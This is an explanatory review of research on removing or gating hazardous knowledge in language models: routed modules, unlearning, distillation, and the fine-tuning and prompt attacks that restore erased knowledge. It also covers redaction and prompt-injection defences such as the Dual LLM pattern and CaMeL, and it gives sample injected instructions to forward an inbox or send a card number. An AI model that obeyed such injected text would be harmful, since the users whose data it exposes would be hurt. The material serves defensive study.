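An ordinary model would need 5% of its training to match the 95% figure but only 1% to match the 99% figure, a fivefold difference. But masking damaged knowledge of neighbouring sciences much more than the weak filter did. It also made the model slightly worse at general subjects, while the filtered models improved because they trained on additional general articles in place of the removed ones. An extra 5% of computation is expensive for a company training a leading model.

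Masking resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. When Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture of biology and other articles, the masked and strictly filtered models took 350 steps to reach the ordinary model's level in biology. The weakly filtered model took 325, and a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method from Li and colleagues, took only 50. The 350 steps used 92 million biology tokens, about two-thirds as many as the original training data contained. The masked model may have recovered slowly partly because it was slightly worse overall. When the researchers stopped training the filtered models early to match its general ability, its recovery was much like that of the weakly filtered model.

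#### Why unlabelled text ends up in the right place

Shilov and colleagues studied absorption more closely with a small model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They treated Spanish as the forbidden subject and hid the labels on some of the Spanish stories. With a fifth of them unlabelled, the model saw 144 million Spanish tokens that any parameter could learn from. After they deleted the reserved parameters, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens:

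965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

They call this fraction leakage. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because a model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny by current standards.

They also measured how strongly unlabelled text would change each group of parameters. Spanish text mostly changed the reserved ones, as expected under absorption, because the model already relies mostly on those parameters for Spanish and so training adjusts them most. This can't be the whole explanation, because the general parameters received updates of similar size from both languages and still retained little Spanish.

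Since the researchers hid the Spanish labels at random, the labelled stories were representative of the unlabelled ones. But a real classifier's mistakes follow a pattern. For example, it might miss most of the dangerous material in lecture notes, and the reserved parameters might then be little use for predicting lecture notes. The Wikipedia experiment is somewhat reassuring because its labels came from a real classifier.

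For access control, the model also has to be good at biology when the reserved parameters are on, so that trusted users can rely on it. This model did poorly, with a compute penalty in biology of 85% even before any deletion. Shilov and colleagues reduced that penalty to 30% by reserving more neurons and letting the biology articles change some shared parameters as well, but removal then became less thorough, with a penalty of 88% after deletion.

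### GRAM

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a version specifically for switching knowledge on and off. They work at the software company AE Studio and at Anthropic, among other places, and they call the method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. In their main experiment it works like this:

1. Before training, the developer chooses the dual-use subjects and adds a small module for each one to every layer. A module is a block of extra neurons beside the layer's main block, and a tenth as wide.
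2. When the model trains on a batch of general text, the main network makes the predictions and learns from them. In one batch out of five, a randomly chosen module joins in, so that the network gets used to working with modules on or off.
3. When the model trains on virology, the main network and the virology module make the predictions together. The module learns from every batch, and the main network from only about half of them.
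4. When the model is in use, the operator keeps the modules that a particular user may have and deletes the rest.

The output of the main block and its modules is then

output = core(x) + t₁ × module₁(x) + … + t₄ × module₄(x)

where x is the input and each t is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

The main network learns some virology by design, so Anthropic's summary for general readers isn't quite right to describe it as frozen whenever the model trains on dual-use text. Roland and colleagues tried different settings and found that the more often the main network learned from the sensitive text, the better the whole model became, including at the subjects they then tried to remove.

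#### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure everything by a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model of the same size on all the data and record how its loss on each subject falls during training. From a curve fitted to these records, they can read off s(ℓ), the number of training steps the ordinary model needed to reach a loss of ℓ. For a model M and a subject D, the ratio is

CR(M, D) = s(loss of M on D) / s(final loss of the ordinary model on D)

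Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps. If M is only as good at virology as the ordinary model was after 6,000 steps, its ratio for virology is 0.6. Subjects the user is allowed to access should score about 1, and removed subjects should score as low as possible.

The first experiment used two million children's stories on 48 topics, with modules for four of the topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline. For comparison, the researchers trained five filtered models. They also tried MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training, and LoRA, which trains small add-ons for each topic on top of a finished model that has never seen those topics.

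| Compute ratio on the stories | GRAM | Filtering | LoRA | MaxEnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General topics | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Retained topics | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Removed topics | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Removed topics, after fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matched filtering on every row, with one training run instead of five. But a ratio of 0.77 on removed topics is high. It means a model without its alien module predicted alien stories as well as the ordinary model did when it was about three-quarters of the way through training. This is probably because most of what helps a model predict alien stories also helps with other children's stories. One test prompt had a boy wake before dawn to a strange whirring outside. The model continued with a small glowing alien when the module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it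 was off.

#### Four dual-use subjects

The more realistic experiment used a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, computer code and scientific papers. The four modules were for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each of these subjects had only about 40 million tokens.

GRAM again roughly matched five separately filtered models. Its four modules can be switched on and off independently, which gives 16 configurations. The researchers didn't report on all 16, but they did test the model with all four modules on, a combination that never occurred in training. It was as good at virology as with the virology module alone. LoRA did about as well as GRAM with one add-on active but got worse with all four.

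GRAM also did better than the alternatives when half of the training data had no labels. In a 400-million-parameter model, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or LoRA. The researchers had to resize the main block and the modules to get this result, and they note that they haven't studied errors that follow a pattern.

Matching a filter is less impressive when the filter removes little knowledge. On the same four subjects, a 200-million-parameter GRAM model had a ratio of 0.69 with the modules off. Rathi and Radford's slowdown is the inverse of this ratio, so their 30-fold slowdown from document filtering corresponds to a ratio of about 0.03. However, medicine made up a large share of their data, while an ordinary model in the GRAM experiments was trained on so little virology that it may not have learned much that a module could store.

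#### Larger models and fine-tuning attacks

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and the ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew. They trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. The largest also did better than expected on retained virology, probably because they had changed one training setting without adjusting another.

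Larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues note in their summary. The ratio falls because these models are further behind an ordinary model of the same size. An attacker would care about how much the model can help, so a larger model with its modules off may be more dangerous than a smaller one with all of them on.

The fine-tuning attack was also mild. The researchers gave the attacker about half a million tokens on each removed subject and let the model train on them repeatedly. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on their filtered models used 305 million tokens over two passes through a far larger collection. GRAM resisted the milder attack about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt mostly failed. Resistance seemed to improve with model size, but the attacker had the same half-million tokens at every size, while the training data grew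 a hundredfold. An attacker targeting a larger model might well collect more.

### What the modules may not separate

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure that it ever will. The experiments stop at the end of pretraining, and nobody knows whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They also measure only how well a model predicts text, not whether it can answer a virologist's question or find a flaw in a program. Models that predict text better are usually better at such tasks too, but a small change in average loss could hide the fact that a model has lost, or kept, one crucial skill.

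Companies may care more about performance and added complexity than about any of this. One reader of *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a forum post in favour of the method, replied that leading companies would choose between routing and filtering by performance, and that routing performed worse. GRAM's results on general text are close enough to the ordinary model's to weaken this objection, at least for small models, but GRAM would still complicate a production system.

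Entangled knowledge is a harder problem. The virology module holds what the model learned mainly from virology papers, including how vaccines work as well as how viruses spread, so deleting it takes both away from the public. As with filtering, the main network keeps the general science from which a capable model might work out a dangerous procedure. Cloud and colleagues hope routing can pick out a narrower set of skills than a filter can, but they accept that removing one capability may unavoidably damage others that depend on it.

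Even small modules don't isolate facts that recur across the training data. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model with a removable part for each of about six million Wikipedia articles. Every article used the same shared neurons plus its own random selection from a common pool. Facts that appeared in only one article ended up in that article's selection, while facts that recurred elsewhere ended up in the shared neurons. Switching off an article's selection removed the facts unique to it and kept the rest, much as if the model had never seen that article.

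This would suit a publisher that has asked a company to withdraw an article, but it is wrong for dangerous knowledge, because a laboratory technique described in 20 papers would stay in the shared neurons. To remove it, a developer would have to treat all 20 papers as a single source, which again requires knowing which documents belong together.

### Who gets the switch, and who could steal it

A company that can switch virology on for some users must decide which users should have access. Wybitul proposes that AI companies work with experts in each field to sort sensitive knowledge into categories, each with its own check on users. For moderately risky material, an identity check costing less than $2 might be enough. For the riskiest, users might need an official certificate for handling dangerous pathogens.

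Companies already vet some customers, but usually for access to a whole model. With modules, a virologist could get the virology module without the cybersecurity one. Deleting a module also helps against attackers who split a dangerous request into many innocent-looking ones, because the model lacks that knowledge however they phrase the questions.

Wybitul acknowledges that these checks would link people's real identities to what they ask, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. They could also shut out legitimate researchers in countries that don't issue the right certificates, so Wybitul suggests manual approval for them. Certificates are also weak evidence of a person's intentions, and someone certified to handle dangerous pathogens has skills that would make them more dangerous if they meant harm. The proposal also leaves most decisions to the companies, which have a commercial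 interest in approving customers.

The modules offer no protection if someone steals the complete weights. When Roland and colleagues gradually raised a module's multiplier t from 0 to 1, the capability rose smoothly to about the level of the ordinary model, with the compute ratio for virology reaching 0.98. A thief could do the same by changing one number, with no training data and hardly any computing power. A module that is only switched off therefore protects less against this kind of theft than even the unlearning methods that fine-tuning quickly undoes.

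Deleting the modules before the weights leave the company avoids this, and Roland and colleagues suggest doing so for open-weight releases. Anyone who downloads such a model would have to train the knowledge back in, as with a filtered one. For its own services, a company could keep the modules on separate, better-guarded machines, but it would have to combine them with the main network whenever a trusted user needed them. Filtering avoids the problem only if the company keeps no model with the dangerous knowledge. If it trains a second, unfiltered model for vetted laboratories, a thief can steal that one instead.

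## Erasing knowledge after training

Filtering and removable modules both require a developer to decide before pretraining which subjects are dangerous. Sometimes a developer only discovers dangerous knowledge later, when running safety tests on the finished model. Starting again would mean another training run, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a large model, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026). Unlearning alters the existing model instead, usually with a short run of fine-tuning.

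Unlearning also works for companies that did not control the pretraining, such as those building products on someone else's open-weight model. Li and colleagues add that customers who fine-tune a model through a company's service may introduce dangerous knowledge, which the company could remove before running the customised version. The developer needs only a sample of the dangerous material for unlearning, whereas a filter has to check every document in the training data.

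*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* stresses that a model, unlike a database, has no record of a fact that a developer could look up and delete. Unlearning methods therefore train the model to respond differently to the forget set, and their success depends on whether this destroys the knowledge or just blocks access to it.

### Training in reverse

The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make a text more probable, and gradient ascent adjusts them to make the forget set less probable. On its own it soon ruins the model, so developers usually add ordinary training on the retain set. The combined method, gradient difference, minimises

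loss = −(loss on the forget set) + λ × (loss on the retain set)

where λ sets how much the retain set counts.

This formula has no built-in stopping point, since a model's predictions of the forget set can always get worse. Negative preference optimization (NPO) addresses this by pushing less hard on a passage once the model assigns it a much lower probability than the original model did. This makes training more stable, but NPO can still wreck the model if the subject is broad and there is no retain term.

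Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishable Deletion* that these methods make particular answers less probable without specifying what should replace them, so the model may produce gibberish or invented facts. The same knowledge may also survive in wordings that the training didn't cover. Even with one of the better recent methods, Yang and colleagues found that a model forgot some examples too little and others too much.

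### RMU

Li and colleagues' method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), changes what happens inside the model. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and passes this to the next layer. RMU trains a few early layers to output the same meaningless list for every token of a dangerous text, which leaves the later layers with very little to work from. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, give a loss with two terms, which in slightly simplified notation is

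L = E_F [ (1/n) Σₜ ‖M(t) − c·u‖² ] + α × E_R [ (1/n) Σₜ ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- E_F is the average over passages from the forget set, and E_R is the average over passages from the retain set.
- Σₜ adds up the results for every token t in a passage, and n is the number of tokens in it.
- M(t) is the representation of t at one chosen layer of the model during unlearning. M₀(t) is its representation at the same layer of the original model, which doesn't change.
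- u is a random vector of length 1, chosen before training begins, and c is a positive number that sets the length of the target c·u.
- ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two representations.
- α sets how much the second term counts.

The first term falls as the representations of forget text move towards c·u, regardless of the text's content. The second falls as the representations of retain text return to their values in the original model. The choice of c matters, and *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) suggests that unlearning can work well when c is larger than the usual length of the forget text's representations.

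Before Li and colleagues used a random target, they used a more elaborate one in an earlier version of the method, called CUT. They recorded the model's internal activity for a prompt that called it a novice at, say, bioterrorism, and subtracted its activity for a prompt that called it an expert. They then pushed the representations of dangerous text in the resulting direction. They found that adjusting three neighbouring layers was enough.

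The early results looked very good. RMU cut the WMDP biology score of Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, from 64.4% to 29.9%, while its MMLU score for general knowledge fell by only one point. Li and colleagues had also tried to recover the knowledge from models treated with CUT. Probes of the models' internal activity did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for a prompt that would make a 34-billion-parameter model answer a dangerous question. The search succeeded against the original model within 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps.

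### What a little retraining brought back

Łucki and colleagues attacked versions of Zephyr trained with RMU, NPO and, for comparison, ordinary refusal training. They counted the most probable answer option as the model's answer, so a model couldn't get a low score simply by refusing.

| WMDP biology score (64.4% before any safeguard) | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
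| Adversarial text added before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Cancelling certain directions in the internal activity | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

The ten examples came from the retain set, so they can't have taught the model the answers. With 1,000 such examples, all three versions recovered completely. The attack in the last row is even clearer evidence, because it restored everything RMU was supposed to have erased without changing the weights. Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, as refusal training does.

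They also explain that the automated prompt search had failed because the noise that RMU adds to the model's internal activity disrupted it. The search worked once they adapted it to allow for this noise. An attack may therefore fail because it is poorly adapted, even when the model still has the knowledge. NPO held up best, but it had lowered the model's MMLU score by six points.

All of these attacks required access to the weights, and Li and colleagues had proposed unlearning for closed models. But the results undermine the main reason to prefer unlearning to refusal training, which was that a jailbroken model would have nothing to reveal.

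Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, worked out a more careful test. Their definition of removal starts from a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the fact, the final weights should be the same, apart from chance, whichever year is correct. In symbols,

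I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the model's weights before unlearning, U(θ) is its weights afterwards, and I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by retraining:

1. They collected facts that the model already knew and that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century.
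2. They unlearned all of these facts.
3. They retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157.

If the 157 facts had really gone, retraining on the others shouldn't have brought them back. Deeb and Roger measured the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method Deeb and Roger tried, including RMU and gradient difference. This rate slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 64% on a test with four options, a model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 39%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of about 56%, which keeps about four-fifths of the original model's lead over guessing.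 On the historical dates, retraining still recovered most of the answers even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that the model's general knowledge collapsed.

The exception was a set of made-up birthdays taught to the model by fine-tuning. After gradient difference, the recovery rate for these was under 35%, close to the 31% accuracy that a model could reach without having seen them. RMU failed even on these birthdays. Many unlearning papers test their methods on invented facts like these, often with TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors. Such tests may make a method look more durable than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

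### The 2026 tests

These experiments are now two years old, and RMU serves mainly as a baseline for newer methods, which have also been vulnerable to fine-tuning. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, each treated with one of nine published methods. The versions' WMDP biology scores started between 20% and 34%. At every learning rate except the lowest, all nine rose to between 57% and 67%, in most cases within 100 training steps.

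One of the nine, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), was designed specifically to withstand fine-tuning. It did so at the lowest learning rate, staying at 31% after 510 steps. But an attacker can choose the rate, and at one ten times higher, TAR reached 64% in under 70 steps.

Rosati and colleagues also offer a theory of why relearning is so fast. The number of training steps depends partly on how far the weights have to move, and a pretrained model's weights are already close to where the attacker wants them. Pushing them further away hasn't helped much. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that unlearning has to change the weights that matter for the forgotten knowledge, since a large change elsewhere mostly damages the rest of the model.

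The number of steps also depends on how sharply the loss curves as the weights change, because a sharper curve forces training to take smaller steps. Rosati and colleagues used this to build a defence that leaves a model's answers unchanged but makes ordinary fine-tuning almost useless. They then proved that an attacker who understands the defence can restore fast training, and that the work required grows only in proportion to the size of the model. The proof applies to a broad class of methods that slow training, so a lasting defence would have to work differently.

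Other recent defences have passed only mild tests. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), fine-tuning on 60 examples from the forget set raised an NPO model's WMDP biology score to 63%, but a version with the new defence reached only 36%. Sixty examples is far less material than O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models. *BLADE* (2026) reports good resistance to adversarial prompts but says the method weakens when an attacker can fine-tune on the original forget data.

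Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, surveyed the field up to the middle of 2026. They distinguished suppressing a model's answers, weakening the internal representations behind them, and true forgetting, which requires the model to match one retrained without the data to be forgotten. None of the methods they reviewed achieved true forgetting, and they consider anything less inadequate for hazardous knowledge. That standard seems too strict, since a method that made recovery slow and difficult would still stop many novices. However, recovery within 100 steps is neither slow nor difficult.

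### Distilling the unlearned model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, had a more promising idea, which began with an experiment on why unlearning fails. They trained one small model, with 100 million parameters, on English and Korean, and another on only English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs, on both English and Korean text, until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, because its weights still held useful traces of the language.

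A new model with random weights has no such traces. When Lee and colleagues trained one to copy the same outputs, it relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Training one model to copy another in this way is called distillation, and companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models. The student adjusts its weights to minimise

Σᵥ p(v) × log( p(v) / q(v) )

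where p(v) is the probability that the teacher gives to v as the next token, q(v) is the probability that the student gives to it, and the sum runs over every possible token.

A developer doesn't have an English-only model to copy, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. Its outputs on Korean text contain little information about Korean, so a student trained to match them learns little Korean. The students resisted relearning far better than their teachers, and in some cases almost as well as a model trained on filtered data.

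The quality of the teacher matters, though. A second experiment was meant to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. One teacher was treated with MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens on forget text. It still got 80% of the additions and subtractions right. An RMU teacher got only 62% right, and its student resisted relearning less well.

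Distilling into an entirely new model takes a lot of computing power, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

Here N is random noise like that used to initialise a new model, β sets the strength of the noise, and α (a different quantity from the α in RMU) runs from 0 for no damage to 1 for complete replacement. With more damage, the knowledge is harder to relearn and the repair takes more computing power. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and needed 60–80% of the computing power used for retraining.

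That is a modest saving for a method whose appeal was avoiding a new pretraining run. The method saves much more on labelling, because only 0.01% of the pretraining data needed labels. A company that already planned to distil its model could add an unlearning step first at little extra cost. Lee and colleagues report that the method also makes unlearning more durable on WMDP, but their comparison with perfect filtering used small models and artificial tasks. Korean made up half of the language model's training data, whereas virology is a tiny part of a real dataset and overlaps with the rest of biology, so it is likely to be harder to separate.

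### Changing the minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the cause of fast relearning in models' representations of text. A few dominant components account for most of the variation between the representations of different texts, and many minor components account for the rest. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of that change while leaving the minor components largely unchanged.

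With some simplifying assumptions, they derived a formula for the share of the change in component k that an attacker reverses:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−a × σₖ² × T)

where σₖ² is the amount of variation in that component, T is the number of relearning steps and a is a constant. Suppose a dominant component varies 100 times as much as a minor one. By the time the attacker has reversed 90% of the change in the dominant component, they have reversed only about 2% of the change in the minor one.

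Their method therefore subtracts the dominant components from the representations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training targets the minor ones. They tried it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which takes the blocks thought to store facts and trains them to produce outputs unrelated to their original ones. They also combined it with an earlier technique called CIR, which removes the dominant components from each weight update. The retraining followed Deeb and Roger's design, in which the attacker trains the model on some of the facts and the researchers test it on the others.

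| WMDP cybersecurity, Llama 3.1 8B | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| RMU + CIR + minor components | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + minor components | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
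| MLP Breaking + CIR + minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

Targeting the minor components made little difference by itself. CIR contributed most of the improvement, and the two together gave a model that regained less than six points and kept nearly all of its general knowledge. This is much better than anything available in 2024. But the attacker in this test could train on only some of the facts. Someone with a large collection of papers on the subject could teach the model the rest directly, and the formula implies that more steps would also recover more of the minor components.

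### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

RMU can also degrade answers unrelated to weapons. Łucki and colleagues asked an RMU model how to protect oneself from bacteria. It first advised washing one's hands, then misspelled "sanitizer", and within a few lines was producing nonsense. Words such as "viruses" and "pathogens" had the same effect. In another prompt, the representations were normal up to the first syllable of "virulence" and scrambled for nearly every token after it. The model's own answer can make the problem worse, because each further mention of bacteria adds more noise.

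Li and colleagues had already seen signs of this. CUT preserved the model's knowledge of college biology and computer science but badly damaged its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The researchers had collected ordinary biology papers as a retain set, but training on these tended to bring the dangerous knowledge back, so they used encyclopaedia text instead. That gave the method no examples of harmless virology to preserve.

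General exams such as MMLU barely show the damage because few of their questions are about neighbouring subjects. Diamant and colleagues therefore wrote a test of safe, expert-level questions close to the WMDP topics, with 100 on biology and 100 on cybersecurity. Before unlearning, their two models answered 98% and 100% of the biology questions correctly. Afterwards, the scores ranged from 26% to 67% across five unlearning methods. When RMU was applied to Zephyr, for example, the MMLU score fell only from 58.7% to 57.6%, while the score on the nearby biology questions fell from 98% to 47%.

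The biology questions call for some caution because GPT-5.2 generated them, and Diamant and colleagues had a human expert check only the cybersecurity set. Still, some of the cybersecurity scores fell just as far, and errors in the questions wouldn't explain why models that had answered almost all of them correctly no longer could.

Diamant and colleagues also measured how much of the forgotten biology they could recover with prompts alone. On a Llama model, RMU and SimNPO, a variant of NPO, initially gave similar WMDP scores of about 25% and 26%. Under the most successful attack, the score rose to only 28% with RMU but to 60% with SimNPO. However, RMU had also cut the model's MMLU score from 60% to 40% and its score on harmless questions about related topics to 26%. RMU may have resisted the attack partly because it had made the model worse at biology in general.

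### Models that reason before they answer

Most of these methods were developed when chatbots answered straight away. Many newer models first write out a chain of reasoning, often several pages long, which can also reveal the forgotten knowledge. A model may state a forgotten fact in its reasoning and then answer "I don't know." Hiding the reasoning from users would help a company that runs its own model, but anyone with the weights can run the model and read its reasoning.

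*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) compared several ways of dealing with this problem, using invented biographies of authors as the forget set. One of them, R²MU, extends RMU by also pushing the representations of the reasoning towards random vectors. It stopped the leaks, but the reasoning collapsed on 95–100% of questions about the forgotten authors. Typically, the model repeated the same few words indefinitely and never reached an answer. That may be acceptable for a dangerous question, but if R²MU reacts to harmless words as RMU does, an ordinary question about bacteria could set off the same loop.

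Maccoby and Wang's alternative leaves the weights unchanged and uses a small classifier to check the reasoning one sentence at a time. When the classifier finds a sentence that reveals forgotten information, the system deletes everything from that sentence onwards and inserts a learned vector that steers the model towards saying it doesn't know. The model then continues, and the classifier checks the new text. On the invented biographies, this removed the forgotten facts from every answer and nearly all of the reasoning, with no collapses. However, the method is a form of output screening, so the knowledge remains in the weights for anyone who downloads the model.

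## Showing each agent only what its task requires

Filtering, removable modules and unlearning all limit the knowledge stored in a model's weights. But much of what an AI system could leak or misuse, such as customer records, private emails and server passwords, was never in its training data. This information reaches the model only through its prompt or tools, so whoever builds the system can decide how much to pass on. That choice matters most for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, such as searching an inbox and then sending a reply.

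*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, set out the security principle of least privilege, which gives every program and user only the access the job requires. In the paper's example, an airline's booking clerk can make or cancel a reservation for a passenger whose name the clerk already has, but can't print the full passenger list. If the police ask for the list, the request has to go to a manager. The principle limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves fewer programs to check when someone misuses information. The military rule of "need-to-know" is the same idea.

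An AI agent can't leak, misuse or be manipulated by information it never receives. If a card number isn't in the prompt, a jailbreak can't extract it and a scheming model can't exploit it. Instructions in a stranger's email have no effect on a model that doesn't read the email. This protection is stronger in one respect than filtering the training data, because a model can't work out a random password from general knowledge, as it might a filtered fact.

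### Redacting the input

Redaction removes the sensitive details from a text and leaves the rest for the model. A hospital that wants a model to draft a letter from a patient's notes could do it like this:

1. Software scans the notes for sensitive spans, or stretches of text. Fixed patterns can find phone numbers and card numbers, while a small model trained for the purpose looks for names, places and dates.
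2. The software replaces each span with a placeholder that shows its type, such as PERSON_1 or DATE_2. The same person gets the same placeholder throughout, so that the text still makes sense.
3. It stores the key, a table matching placeholders to real values, where the model can't access it.
4. The model writes the letter using the placeholders.
5. The software looks up each placeholder in the key and restores the real value before anyone reads the letter.

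Everything depends on the scan. Suppose it finds 99% of sensitive spans and a patient's file contains 50 of them. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one span gets through is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Even with a detector that finds 99.9%, the chance is about 5%. Misses probably cluster on nicknames, misspellings and unusual names, so some patients would be much more exposed than others. An occasional miss may be tolerable if the hospital only wants to send less personal data to an outside company, but a missed password is not tolerable.

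A person may still be identifiable after every name is removed. A town of 50,000 people has about 25,000 women, of whom roughly 300 are 43 years old. If one person in 300 does a certain job, the age, the job and the word "she" may be enough to identify someone. Saltzer and Schroeder raised a similar problem with a salary file whose users can see averages but not individual figures. Someone who learns the average for ten employees and for nine of them can calculate the tenth salary.

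The more a hospital redacts, the less useful the text becomes. A model can't check a dose without the patient's age, or notice that two prescriptions overlap without their dates. Placeholders such as "twelve days after DATE_1" preserve some of this information, but the details that help the model can also help someone identify the patient.

Redaction also does not block hostile instructions. An email with the names masked can still contain an instruction to send the customer's card number to a certain address. The model could obey without seeing the number by writing the placeholder CARD_1 in a message, which the software would then replace with the real number. Hiding a secret from the model is therefore not enough to protect it if the model can still choose where it is sent.

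### Separating the planner from the reader

Security researchers call this kind of attack a prompt injection. It works because the model receives the user's request and the stranger's text as a single stream of tokens and has no reliable way to obey one and ignore the other. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives text from outside. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

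When a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1. It then sends a command to summarize $VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as $VAR2. The privileged model then sends a command to show $VAR2 to the user. It receives only the variable names, not the text of the email or the summary, except when the quarantined model's answer is chosen from a fixed list, such as "urgent" or "not urgent". The controller can check such an answer before passing it on.

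Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

The pattern also had a flaw, which Debenedetti and colleagues corrected in 2025 with CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind. Although the quarantined model has no tools, its answers can affect what the tools do. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a request to send a document to Bob, whose address is in a file of meeting notes. Someone who has tampered with the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The privileged model will then send the document there without seeing the address.

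Willison also gives a simpler request, to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles it in five steps:

1. The planner, which is the privileged model, reads the request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the last email, ask the reader for Bob's address, send the reminder to that address.
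2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches labels that record where the email came from and who may see it.
3. The interpreter passes the email to the reader, which is the quarantined model. The reader has to answer with an email address and nothing else.
4. The interpreter gives the address the same labels as the email, because it came from the email.
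5. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a policy that the recipient must be someone the user trusts. If the address is on the user's list, the reminder goes out. If not, the system asks the user.

Suppose an attacker wrote the email and included an instruction for the assistant to forward the whole inbox. The planner never reads the instruction, and its program has no step for forwarding, so the inbox isn't forwarded. If the email gives a false address for Bob, the reader may well return that address, but the policy will hold the reminder until the user approves it.

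The labels have to follow the data through every calculation. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, use four levels, in increasing order of suspicion: trusted, user, untrusted, and output from the reader. If the program calculates z from x and y, then

label(z) = max( label(x), label(y) )

This idea is also old. Saltzer and Schroeder described a system called ADEPT that gave each new file the highest secrecy classification of any data used to create it.

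Nikolaou and colleagues also check the planner's program before it runs. Their software maps every path the program could take and tests whether a rule holds on all of them, for example that the program never disconnects a computer from the network without approval. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after hours of work. CaMeLoT rejects the plan before any step runs and shows the planner the path that broke the rule, so the planner can add the approval and try again.

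The separation also has a privacy benefit. The planner has to be a strong model, probably on a company's servers, but it sees only the request. The reader can be a small model on the user's own computer, so the company that runs the planner never receives the emails.

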